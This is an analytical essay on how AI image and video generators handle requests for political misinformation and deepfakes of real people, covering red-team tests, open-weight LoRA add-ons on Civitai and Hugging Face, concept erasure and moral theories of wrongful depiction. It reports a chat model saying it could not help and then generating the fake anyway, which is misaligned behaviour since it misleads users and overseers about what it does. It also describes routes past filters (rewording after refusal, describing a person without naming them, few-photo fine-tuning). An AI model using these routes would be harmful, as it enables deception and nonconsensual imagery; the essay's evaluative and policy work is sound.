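The results of these tests can depend on when they were run. Greene and colleagues, whose weekly prompts about eight American politicians also revealed OpenAI's inconsistent blocking, found that Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October 2024. Then, without any clear change in its policy, it blocked about 64% of the prompts until two weeks after the election. During that period it blocked 96% of the prompts about people on the two presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about other politicians. Tests of Stability AI's safeguards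 for politicians would therefore have led to opposite conclusions in mid-October and a week later.

StarryAI, the third system in the study, blocked nothing in 18 weeks. Greene and colleagues built their prompts from news headlines, including one about Tim Walz holding a rally in Wisconsin. A picture of a politician at a rally is unlikely to harm anyone, so StarryAI's record isn't a 100% failure rate. The study, which Microsoft helped fund, measures how much political imagery each company refused, harmful or not.

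### Sora 2 and the claims of the previous fortnight

Two weeks after OpenAI released Sora 2, two NewsGuard analysts asked it for videos of 20 false claims that had just spread online. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, report that the model made realistic videos for 16 of them, 11 on the first attempt. When it refused, the analysts reworded the request up to twice, which produced the other five.

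The testers left out six recent claims about named public officials because OpenAI had said that Sora would block public figures. The 80% is therefore a failure rate for false news in general, and is only weak evidence about how Sora depicts real people. Most of the videos showed an invented newsreader announcing the claim. Others showed a Moldovan election official destroying pro-Russian ballots, American immigration officers detaining a toddler, and a Coca-Cola spokesperson withdrawing the company's sponsorship of the Super Bowl. These people are invented, but a viewer who believed the Moldovan video would be misled about real officials.

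Sora refused to depict four claims: two about health, one blaming Israel for an attack on a British synagogue, and one that the National Guard pepper-sprayed left-leaning protesters. Rubinson and Chomnalez found no clear reason why it refused these and not the others. They had also identified three viral Sora videos that people cited as proof that police had pepper-sprayed Antifa protesters. The videos drew millions of views, and many viewers believed them even though Sora's watermark was visible.

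NewsGuard tested the rule on public figures separately. Sora blocked prompts that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but on 10 October a prompt that described him without naming him produced videos of a man who looked like him. The same prompt failed on several accounts five and six days later, and similar attempts to depict Trump and Elon Musk also failed. OpenAI may have fixed the gap within the week, or the first result may have been chance. The evidence on named people is much more favourable to OpenAI than the 80% figure is.

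### Google's rules and Google's results

Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator in its Gemini app, in November 2025. In *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) describe testing it with 30 false claims, five each on health, American politics, European politics, the Middle East, big brands and Russian influence operations. The generator made a convincing image for all 30 on the first attempt. With so few claims, the true rate for similar ones could be as low as about 90%, but that would hardly change the conclusion.

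Nine of the prompts involved public figures, and the system depicted them every time. One image showed Trump announcing the end of tariffs on China, and another showed the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., linking Tylenol to autism at a government podium. When the analysts asked for an MSNBC broadcast about an invented Israeli threat, the system added Nicolle Wallace, a real anchor on the channel, whom they had not requested.

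Google has published different rules for different customers. The celebrity filter on Imagen applies to developers who use Google Cloud, and the documentation for Veo, the video model, implies that only projects on its allowlist can depict prominent people photorealistically. Chomnalez and Rubinson found no stated rule against depicting public figures in the Gemini app, which is for the public. Google's general AI policy forbids users from spreading misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes" and harmful health practices "in order to deceive". To enforce that rule, Google would need to know the user's purpose.

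Techyes' *Googles nano banana pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*, a copy of a Verge article from the same month, gives a different account. It describes Gemini as heavily filtered and says that Google has no official list of banned content but prohibits content involving real figures such as the president. The test results fit NewsGuard's account better, and so does PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025), which found few safeguards on recreating someone's likeness. If Google had an internal rule against depicting the president, the system didn't enforce it.

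In February 2026 NewsGuard asked three generators for photographs of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with five politicians. According to The Star's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images ‘in seconds’, study says* (2026), Grok Imagine made all five, Gemini made four and ChatGPT made none. Gemini refused only Trump, whom it had depicted in the earlier test, and placed Zelensky, Netanyahu, Macron and Keir Starmer with Epstein in settings such as parties, a private jet and a beach. Google may have added a protection for Trump, or Gemini may have treated that scene as more harmful than the others, but a test of five politicians can't show which.

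ChatGPT's refusal cited the sexual abuse that the scenes implied. OpenAI's policy allows users to depict politicians, so the refusal concerned what the pictures would suggest about them. This is a better reason to refuse than fame, because a false association with Epstein would damage a private person at least as much as a president.

Fake pictures of Epstein with New York mayor Zohran Mamdani and his mother had already drawn millions of views on X. AFP's fact-checkers detected Google's SynthID watermark in them. Google responded that the watermark makes its images easy to identify, though this only helps people who run the detector.

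Google thus applied stricter published limits to software developers than to anyone with a Gemini account. The developers' filter reportedly rejected a licensed artist's photograph, while a Gemini user could get a realistic picture of the French president beside Epstein. Google could defend some difference, since a developer may build a product for millions of users, but the lack of a clear public rule for the app is harder to defend. NewsGuard tested Google's image tools and not Veo, so these results don't show how well the allowlist works.

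### Tests since August 2026

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested the major chatbots before the 2026 US midterms. Lawrence Norden, who helped write the study, described the results in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). When researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories about elections, every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning. But every AI tool they used to make images and other media produced at least some deceptive material about the same theories.

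When asked to write a hundred prompts for such material, most of the chatbots refused, but Grok complied. ChatGPT's slower "thinking" mode refused to make a fake federal document about a cover-up of election fraud, but its faster mode ended up producing one. Some tools added government seals and real officials that the researchers hadn't asked for. Norden gave no overall failure rate, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of failure than of how common they are.

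In Germany, the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots to turn eight false claims, including one that the chancellor had resigned, into news posts that looked like they came from real outlets. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* reports that ChatGPT made most of them immediately and the rest after simple workarounds. Gemini also complied, though less convincingly. Copilot added a small AI label every time, and Meta AI produced one image but left out the false claim. In one run, ChatGPT wrote that it couldn't help and then generated the graphic anyway, so a refusal in the chat doesn't guarantee that the system has blocked the image.

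In CORRECTIV's test, ChatGPT imitated the German broadcaster Tagesschau but not the BBC or the New York Times. OpenAI didn't explain the difference. A list of protected outlets compiled mainly with English-language media in mind would produce this pattern. CORRECTIV warned that other prompts or outlets could give different results and that its test was not an overall assessment of the models.

OpenAI took a more promising approach to the midterms, announcing in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it now stylises some election images, presumably so that viewers won't mistake them for photographs. That resembles a rule allowing caricature but not photorealism. Yet in late October NewsGuard found that OpenAI's new generator illustrated false claims about candidates in 80% of cases. A drawing of a candidate taking a bribe could count as a failure in such a test and still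 be much less deceptive than a photograph.

The newest result, from 4 December, is NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*, which reports that ChatGPT's new image generator readily makes fake front pages of real newspapers, with false claims about European leaders. Stylising the leader's face would do little to help, because readers trust a front page for its masthead and headline.

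### Why the safeguards failed

Some requests get through because they describe a person without naming them. The Zelensky videos are an example, and DALL·E 3 had the same weakness. An output check that recognises faces can catch these pictures regardless of the prompt's wording, but only if the person is on its list.

A scene can also be harmful without containing anything that a filter forbids. An image of boxes of ballots in a dumpster, for example, has no nudity, violence or famous face. In the Verge's test, Nano Banana Pro did not refuse requests for inflammatory scenes that named nobody. A better face classifier would not block any of these images.

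In other cases, the provider's policy allows depicting the person, and the safeguards work as designed. OpenAI lets users depict adult politicians who haven't opted out, and Google had published no rule against doing so with Gemini. In the Tow Center's test of six generators, described in Columbia Journalism Review, Grok placed all fifteen well-known people at a protest, while Sora was highly restrictive. A picture of JD Vance at a protest may mislead nobody, so the test shows how permissive each system was, and a company could reasonably be proud of a permissive result.

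New events are the hardest cause to fix. NewsGuard chose claims only days or weeks old, too recent for a model to have learned about them in training. If a Moldovan official really had destroyed ballots, a news site might legitimately ask for a labelled reconstruction, and its prompt would read the same as the hoaxer's. The system would have to search the news during the request to find out whether the event happened.

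This problem may be more manageable for elections. Norden told Hendrix that false claims about voting repeat the same few themes every cycle, such as stuffed ballot boxes and untrustworthy mail ballots. The chatbots already recognise these themes in conversation. A provider could use that ability for image requests too, for instance by adding a visible notice to any realistic scene of ballot fraud. Some filmmakers would get a notice they didn't want, but the model wouldn't have to determine what happened in a particular county.

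Finally, a model can add a real person unprompted, as Nano Banana Pro did with Wallace. A prompt check could not catch this because the request doesn't mention the person. The provider could train the model to use invented faces when the user names nobody, which would inconvenience almost no one.

### How one generator can score both 1% and 80%

Suppose a provider tests its generator with 1,000 prompts. Fifty ask for fake news scenes, and 950 ask for nudity, gore and other forbidden content. The generator returns images that break the provider's policy for 5 of the 950. It also returns realistic pictures for 25 of the 50 news scenes, but only 5 of these break the policy, because the other 20 show no real person. The provider reports 10 violations, a violation rate of 1%.

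An outside group then tests the same generator with only the 50 news prompts. The group counts every realistic picture that supports the false claim. When the generator refuses a request, the group rewords it up to twice, which yields another 15 pictures. The table adds these changes one at a time.

| Change in the test | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own test, one attempt per prompt | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
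| Use only the news prompts | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| Count any realistic picture that supports the claim | 25 of 50 | 50% |
| Allow two rewordings after a refusal | 40 of 50 | 80% |

NewsGuard's test of Sora 2 shows the effect of repeated attempts. Sora produced the requested video on the first attempt for 55% of the topics, and rewording the prompts raised that to 80%, or 16 of 20. If each attempt had had an independent 55% chance of success, three attempts per topic would have produced about 18 videos. Sora probably blocked some topics more consistently than others, though a difference of two videos could be chance.

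The choice of prompts also affected the 80% figure, which would have been 62% (16 of 26) if Rubinson and Chomnalez had kept the six claims about named officials and Sora had blocked them all. Leaving those claims out was reasonable, because the analysts wanted to know what Sora would do outside its stated limits. But it means the 80% doesn't measure how well OpenAI enforced those limits.

Repeated attempts help users most when a system blocks prompts inconsistently, as OpenAI's did in the study by Greene and colleagues. Rewording gained users little in that study because OpenAI also removed politicians' names from the prompts. A system without that safeguard would have produced the deepfake.

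A provider's 1% figure is useful for comparing two versions of a product on the same prompts and for judging how well the product's checks enforce the provider's policy. An election official can't use it to judge how easily somebody could fake a picture of ballot fraud, because such requests are a small part of the test and may not count as violations. NewsGuard's 80% is a fairly good guide for the official because it applies to someone who wants a particular fake and will try a few times, as a hoaxer realistically would.

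NewsGuard's tests are a poor guide to the overall quality of the safeguards. Like OpenAI's 2026 tests, they included no requests that a system ought to accept, so they don't measure over-refusal. NewsGuard also sells its data on false claims to AI companies, which gives it a commercial reason to publicise failures, although it describes its methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. A system's score on invented news also may not predict how it treats a private person's photograph. In the Reuters test of sexualised edits, Grok complied with most requests and its rivals with none.

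None of these rates measures how many harmful pictures people make. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-made falsehoods account for nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity examines. This is evidence that fakes circulate widely, but fact-checkers choose what to examine, and nobody can tell from a viral fake how many similar requests a generator refused.

Providers could estimate the number themselves by reviewing a random sample of users' images, but the sample would have to be very large. OpenAI's users make 3 million images in about eight minutes. If one image in 100,000 broke the policy, a random sample of that size would contain about 30 violations, enough for a rough estimate.

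## Open-weight models: depictions that no provider can refuse

A provider can review a sample of its users' images only because people make them on its servers. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer doesn't receive that person's requests, so it can't refuse them or close an account.

Most of the safeguards in ChatGPT and similar products are programs separate from the image model. A developer can include a filter with a downloadable model, but users run the model on their own computers and can turn the filter off. The only limits certain to come with the model are those in its parameters, such as a poor ability to depict nudity when the training data contained none.

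That freedom has good uses. The developer whom Google's filter stopped from depicting a licensed artist could have used an open model with only the artist's permission. A cartoonist could draw a head of government who had opted out of ChatGPT's images, and a family could animate an old photograph without uploading it to a company. But someone could use the same model just as easily to make fake nude images of a colleague.

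### How a small file adds one person

An image model usually can't draw a private person from a name. Users can change this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on pictures they choose.

The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. An image model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Retraining all of them takes a lot of memory, so LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA instead of W. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, the correction needs only 16,000 numbers, less than 2% as many.

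The result is a small file that works with the base model. A user who loads it can put the person from the training photographs into any scene the base model can draw.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that many creators had used as few as 20 pictures of a person, and that one tutorial promised a finished add-on in 15 minutes on a consumer computer. Verma and colleagues estimate that ordinary training takes hundreds of pictures. An add-on probably needs fewer because the base model can already generate faces, and the extra training focuses on one person's face. A colleague with a public Instagram account has quite possibly posted 20 pictures of themselves.

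### Counting the add-ons

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute studied models shared on Civitai, which specialised in image generation, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind. They used the models' names, tags, descriptions and download counts, and for ethical reasons generated no images.

Uploaders on Civitai could tag a model "Celebrity". An initial check showed that almost all models with this tag were meant for photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, so the researchers collected all of them. They found 34,439 models, four-fifths of them LoRA add-ons, with 14.9 million downloads in total, or about 430 per model on average.

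Wagner and Cetinić (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, got a similar number from a different tag. Of the 221,304 Civitai files they surveyed, 33,804, or 15%, carried a label for add-ons that replicate a real person. Both counts rely on uploaders to label their files honestly, and neither includes add-ons that people kept or shared privately.

Some of the people shown were hardly celebrities. Over 1,000 of the models had tags connecting the person to Instagram, and one of those people had fewer than 10,000 followers.

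To find out who the add-ons depicted, Hawkins and colleagues searched both sites for versions of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They dropped rarely used versions and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349.

| Model family and site | Versions checked | Made to depict a real person | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
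| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14% |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |

The two sites are not strictly comparable because the researchers checked only LoRA add-ons on Civitai but all kinds of versions on Hugging Face. The Flux model family came out in August 2024, and by December, 44% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues think Flux's better image quality and easier fine-tuning explain the rise.

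About 96% of the roughly 2,080 models in the third column depicted women, judging by the names. On Civitai, the models of women accounted for 98% of the downloads. Of the site's 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups.

The study can't show how many people made sexual images with these files. Download counts don't measure how many images were made, since one downloaded file can produce thousands or none. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and very few had an explicit tag, but Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags.

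Paid requests better show what people wanted. Civitai let users post "bounties", offers of virtual currency for making a particular image or model. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of them from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 asked for a depiction of a real person, 289 of which targeted women. Some were sexually explicit, which broke Civitai's rules. The true number may be higher, because the researchers sorted the requests with GPT-4.1, which refused to process very explicit pictures. For requests Civitai had rated as adult, they could give it only the titles and descriptions.

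### Civitai's change of policy

Until May 2025, Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but allowed add-ons for depicting them. The rule covered only what appeared on Civitai's own pages. An uploader could comply by showing clothed example pictures, and users then downloaded the file and made whatever they liked on their own computers. Maiberg (2025) writes in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that the add-ons included some for depicting completely unknown private people, and that Civitai's policies had done little to make the site less important to people making nonconsensual pornography.

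Civitai changed its policy within weeks, under pressure from a payment company. Early in May, it banned some kinds of adult content, stopped people earning money from real-person content and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Taking away the money probably would not have reduced the supply much. Hawkins and colleagues calculated that all the "Celebrity" models together had earned about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents each.

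The payment company was not satisfied, and by 20 May Civitai could no longer take card payments. Two days later, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image based on a real person, "regardless of context or rating". The ban covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face. Civitai's rule, once looser than ChatGPT's, was now stricter than DALL·E 3's, which had covered only public figures.

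Civitai also cited the Take It Down Act, which had become law that week, and the EU's AI Act. But the American law concerns intimate images and would not have required anyone to delete a model for making non-intimate portraits of Harrison Ford. Civitai said the change was a condition for continuing talks with new payment partners, which better explains the breadth of the ban. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a rival site, soon restricted celebrity models "temporarily" for the same reason.

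### Where the add-ons went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Users had begun archiving them before the ban, but Civitai made many inaccessible sooner than the archivists expected. One archivist told Maiberg that many thousands could not be saved.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced over 5,000 of the deleted models, about a tenth of the number Civitai deleted, to Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them again under generic names. The share that survived must be larger, because the journalists looked at only one site and people had already downloaded Civitai's celebrity models millions of times. Still, the models became harder to find, because people could no longer search for them by name on Civitai.

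It's not clear that the new copies broke Hugging Face's rules. 404 Media found nothing in the company's content policy that explicitly prohibited models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues had quoted a clause against publishing content without the explicit consent of the people represented, and thought it probably covered every such model they found there. Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. For its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer sent the company links to models that reporters had found, and the company removed some but not all of them.

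In July 2026 AI Forensics looked at Hugging Face's Spaces, small web apps that let visitors run a model without downloading it. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, writes that seven of the nine top image tools would undress a woman in response to a plain request. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any evidence of moderation. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or about six in ten of all monitored requests, tried to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. These figures describe image tools that AI Forensics chose to study or built itself, and most activity on Hugging Face doesn't involve images.

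The findings drew official attention within days. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). On 30 July, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking Hugging Face's chief executive what the company would do about sexual deepfakes of women and children.

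The nine tools edit a photograph that the user supplies, so nobody has to train an add-on first, and a ban like Civitai's would not affect them. But a Space runs on a company's servers, where the company could check both prompts and outputs. Many people who use open models never run them at home, and a host could refuse their requests as OpenAI does.

### Removing a person from the model itself

Developers can try to change a model before they release it to people who will run it at home. Concept erasure aims to make a trained model unable to depict a particular person, style or kind of content while leaving its other abilities unchanged. Retraining from scratch without pictures of the person would be cleaner but far more expensive.

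Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published one of the best-known methods, Erased Stable Diffusion, in 2023. Stable Diffusion makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step it predicts which part of the unfinished picture is noise, and the prompt shifts that prediction.

The method uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and the other learns. The frozen copy predicts the noise in an unfinished picture twice, with the person's name as the prompt and with no prompt at all. The difference between the two predictions shows how the name pulls the picture towards that person. Training then teaches the other copy to respond to the name by moving the opposite way. It does this by minimising

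‖ε_new(x, c, t) − [ε_old(x, t) − η(ε_old(x, c, t) − ε_old(x, t))]‖²

where x is the unfinished picture, t the step, c the name, and ε_old and ε_new the predictions of the frozen and learning copies. The number η sets how hard to push. Suppose that at one point in the picture the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without the name and 0.5 with it. The name adds 0.3, so with η at 1 the learning copy's target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The method needs no photographs of the person, because the frozen copy already contains what it has to remove.

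A good test of erasing a person from a model has to check that the model can no longer depict that person, can still depict other people and still produces good pictures. Shilin Lu and colleagues tested their own method, MACE, this way in 2024. They took 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion could draw recognisably, erased 100 and kept the other 100 for comparison. They then ran celebrity-recognition software on newly generated portraits of both groups. To check image quality, they generated pictures from everyday captions and measured how closely these resembled real photographs and matched their captions.

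They combined the two recognition rates into one score. If e is the share of portraits in which the software still recognises an erased person, and k is the share in which it recognises a person the model was supposed to keep, the score is 2 / (1/(1 − e) + 1/k). With made-up rates of 5% for e and 85% for k, the score is about 0.90. A model so damaged that it drew only noise would erase everyone perfectly but score zero, because k would be zero.

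Lu and colleagues erased all 100 celebrities from one model, whereas earlier methods could typically erase fewer than five concepts at a time. In 2025 the developers of another method, SPEED, reported erasing 100 concepts in about five seconds. Developers therefore now have little excuse to skip erasure because of the computation it requires. However, researchers have gotten models treated with several of these methods to depict supposedly erased people again.

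These tests also measure success only for people whom celebrity-recognition software can identify, so they provide little evidence about minor influencers. Erasure, like leaving famous faces out of the training data, blocks satire along with forgery and does not protect the colleague. Somebody also has to write the list of people to erase, which OpenAI wanted to avoid when it dropped its blocklist. For a public figure mainly worried about pornography, a model that draws nudity badly may offer more protection than one that can't reproduce their face.

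### The remaining policy choices

Developers can best control nudity by leaving explicit pictures out of the training data. This is a better first step than leaving out famous faces because it doesn't restrict political satire. Hawkins and colleagues recommend stricter filtering of explicit material but expect it to have a limited effect, because users can fine-tune a model after they download it. Filtering also doesn't change older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, which still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face at the time of their research.

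A developer can also change the licence of a model that is already public. In July 2025 Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, prohibited sexually explicit uses, and Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would drop Stability AI's core models from its own image generator. Licences can constrain businesses that a developer can find and sue, but they have little effect on an anonymous user who has a copy of the model.

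Duties on hosting sites look more promising, because most people who want an add-on can't or won't make one. Civitai has shown that a host can enforce a rule it cares about. The site tolerated models of adult celebrities but strictly prohibited models designed for photorealistic depictions of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found none of the prohibited models there. A host could also ban prolific uploaders, such as the user who had uploaded 975 of the site's "Celebrity" models.

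Hugging Face could have found many of the 5,000 reuploaded models itself. The journalists found them using a spreadsheet from Wagner and Cetinić that listed the deleted files and their hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so hosts that shared such a list could block exact copies automatically. Hash matching wouldn't catch new add-ons, and Maiberg points out that automated systems can't recognise a model of somebody who isn't famous.

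Hosts could instead require uploaders to provide evidence of consent before publishing any model that depicts a person, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest. Civitai said it was working with other companies on standards for verifying consent, and a live face scan like Sora's would be one way to do it. The rule would keep out satirical models, such as the two of Vladimir Putin that 404 Media found among the reuploaded files. But a host can't limit a downloaded add-on to cartoons, as a company can with a generator that runs on its own servers. People who want to mock Putin can still use a commercial product that allows caricature, so the loss is fairly small.

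The payment companies got faster results than two years of critical reporting. They also had no reason to distinguish a picture of Harrison Ford in a hat from a nude of a streamer, and users had no way to appeal their decision. They have power only over businesses that need to take card payments, and the volunteers who moved the add-ons to Hugging Face were not selling anything.

That leaves the criminal law, which can apply to what people do on their own computers if it covers making an image as well as sharing one, as English law now does. It doesn't restrict the model or its legitimate users. Hawkins and colleagues would go further and let regulators intervene with anyone who creates or uses a model of an identifiable person without consent. That would also cover the Putin satirist, and perhaps a family training an add-on on a dead grandfather's pictures, so an offence limited to sexual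 images seems better targeted.

Detection is the main difficulty, and stricter laws on sharing may make it worse. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes users learning to make such images in private as the legal risks of sharing them grow. The police are unlikely to hear of a picture someone makes at home and shows to nobody, unless they search the computer for some other reason.

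## Moral accounts of wrongful depiction, applied to six requests

A fake depiction of a real person that its maker shows to nobody deceives no viewer, damages no reputation and never reaches the person depicted. If making it is still wrong, a rule based only on harm or deception is incomplete.

### The fake that nobody sees

In 2020 Carl Öhman, who studies the ethics of technology, imagined someone who uses another person's public pictures to make a pornographic deepfake, knowing that the person would disapprove. The software guarantees that the person can never find out and that nobody else can get the file. Öhman expected most people to think this is wrong. But most people don't object to private sexual fantasies, which also use a real person's appearance without permission. Unless the two differ in some morally important way, either the private fake is acceptable or ordinary fantasies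 aren't. Öhman called this the pervert's dilemma.

The obvious differences between a fake and a fantasy don't resolve the dilemma. A fake used to take more work, but nobody thinks fakes became harmless once they took a single click. A file can leak, unlike a thought, but Öhman's example rules out leaks. The philosopher John Danaher, writing on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2020), describes the usual reaction to deepfake pornography as intuitive disapproval, which gives little guidance on new cases until someone identifies the reason for it.

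Öhman argued that one secret fake, taken alone, is no worse than a fantasy, and that the wrong lies in the wider practice. People make these fakes overwhelmingly of women, and together the fakes help reduce women to sexual objects, though no single one does. Hawkins and colleagues also found that the targets are mostly women, who were depicted by nearly all the models of real people they identified.

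Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, accepts that this explains much of what is bad about deepfake pornography, but gives a counterexample. If the secret fake depicted a rich, white, heterosexual man, most people would still think the maker had wronged him, and the oppression of women can't be the reason.

Öhman's argument is stronger against a provider than against one user. A user can say that a single picture makes no difference to how society treats women, but a provider's rule determines whether millions of pictures can be made.

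### Whether the person would object

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), Adrienne de Ruiter argues that a deepfake can be acceptable if the person depicted consents or at least probably wouldn't disapprove, if the maker announces that it is fake, and if the maker has no malicious intent. De Ruiter gives the most weight to the person's objection.

De Ruiter bases this partly on Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. That principle covers many kinds of mistreatment, so de Ruiter adds the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that people are their bodies, rather than merely having them. Others know us by our faces and voices, which is why a realistic fake is so hard to disown. A woman called Kate, whose face someone had put into a sex video, described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!"

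De Ruiter concludes that people have a moral right to digital self-representation but limits it to hyper-realistic footage, so a politician can't use it to stop a cartoonist.

It also doesn't always require permission in advance. De Ruiter mentions a husband who made a deepfake of his wife appearing on a late-night talk show. The clip didn't deceive her, and if she enjoyed the joke, it hardly matters that she hadn't agreed to it beforehand. Sora's rule would have blocked the video until she enrolled and shared her likeness.

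Permission is also not always enough. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician who agrees to let his team secretly order a fake recording of him insulting a minority. The recording is recognisably fake so that he can deny responsibility, but its purpose is to raise ethnic tension and win votes. It wrongs the minority, whose consent nobody sought.

This view's weakness is its treatment of criticism. In 2018 BuzzFeed published a realistic video to warn viewers about deepfakes. In it, Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump before the comedian Jordan Peele revealed that he was supplying the words. If a depiction is wrong whenever its subject objects, Obama could have made the video wrong by objecting to it, and Kamala Harris could have done the same to the parody of her campaign advertisement. De Ruiter only outlines the right and leaves its exact scope to later work, but the right would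 need an exception for such cases.

### Harms that need no deceived viewer

Rini and Cohen begin *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022) with a political legend about Lyndon Johnson that they consider almost certainly untrue. In the legend, Johnson told an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. When the aide protested that nobody would believe it, Johnson answered that he only wanted to make the man deny it.

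A deepfake can do the same. If a fake video of the act spread widely enough, the politician would eventually have to hold a press conference about it, even if everyone knew it was false. Rini and Cohen call this illocutionary harm, which means illegitimately forcing a person to say something they didn't want to say. They regard it as an injury to the person as a speaker, separate from any damage to reputation or peace of mind.

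A fake video can wrong someone even if what it shows her saying is true. In 2001 a tabloid published real photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. She didn't want to deny the relationship but wasn't ready to discuss it, and she could avoid the subject because most reporters let her. If someone had circulated a realistic fake video of her announcing that she was a lesbian, she would have had to either confirm it or lie.

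Rini and Cohen also describe "virtual domination," in which the maker of a pornographic deepfake treats a particular woman as a toy that does whatever the maker orders. This wrongs her even if nobody believes the footage is real.

The most speculative harm they describe is to memory. In one experiment they cite, researchers photographed people with their favourite brands and later showed them doctored pictures with different ones. Many accepted the new brands as their favourites. In another, people who saw fake video of themselves cheating in a gambling game signed false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. Someone who repeatedly altered a victim's party videos could make the victim distrust their memory altogether.

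Rini and Cohen concede that rumours, forged letters and crude edits can cause the same harms, but argue that the difference is how many people can now cause them, since a jealous co-worker, for example, no longer needs a forger's skill.

The word "illegitimately" raises a harder problem. A reporter who publishes a true story about a bribe also forces a politician to speak, but does so legitimately. The pig video is different because it is fabricated, but satire is fabricated too, and a good parody may force its target to respond. Someone still has to decide which fabrications put legitimate pressure on people in power.

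### Permission as a matter of authority

In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn (2025) argues that neither defamation nor privacy explains what is wrong with deepfake pornography. A picture is defamatory only if it makes its subject look depraved or ridiculous, and a sexual picture need not do that. A fake made from a public photograph exposes nothing private, because the scene never happened.

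Benn explains the wrong as a lack of consent. Agreeing to sex isn't agreeing to a recording of it, so a hidden camera in a rented flat wrongs the couple it films. Sexual images therefore need separate consent, and Benn extends this requirement to any pornography that uses a person, their likeness or their photograph, even if the photograph has been altered until nobody could recognise them. An output check for recognisable faces would allow such a picture.

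Kirkpatrick's account is broader and covers every kind of realistic fake. A trespasser who walks through your house wrongs you even if they break nothing and you never find out, because you have the authority to decide who comes in. In Kirkpatrick's view, people have similar authority over the use of their face and voice to generate new performances.

Two of Kirkpatrick's examples separate this wrong from harm and deception. In one, a man who is owed £50 steals the debtor's chequebook and forges a cheque for that amount. The amount is right, but the forger has made a decision that belonged to the debtor. In the other, someone uses a body double and a face swap to copy, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor performed and agreed to release. The copy reveals nothing new and gives no false impression of what the actor has done, yet Kirkpatrick thinks it wrongs the actor. Labelling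 the copy as fake wouldn't make it acceptable, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't make the forgery acceptable.

Kirkpatrick distinguishes depicting a person from simulating one so that the theory doesn't condemn ordinary uses of pictures. Under the theory, it is fine to show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, paint a celebrity in oils, or draw a crude caricature of a politician. A painter uses their own skill to interpret the subject, whereas a deepfake processes the subject's features to produce what appears to be the subject's own performance.

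AI cartoons don't fit neatly on either side. A user who types a prompt contributes little drawing skill, and the model uses what it learned from photographs of the politician's face, but nobody could mistake the cartoon for the politician's own performance. The last point seems more important, because otherwise a generated cartoon would wrong a politician when an identical hand-drawn one would not.

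### What people think when researchers ask them

Öhman was guessing about what most people think, and Kirkpatrick admits to an "intuition stalemate" over private fakes. Surveys can test claims about what people find wrong, though they can't settle whether it is wrong.

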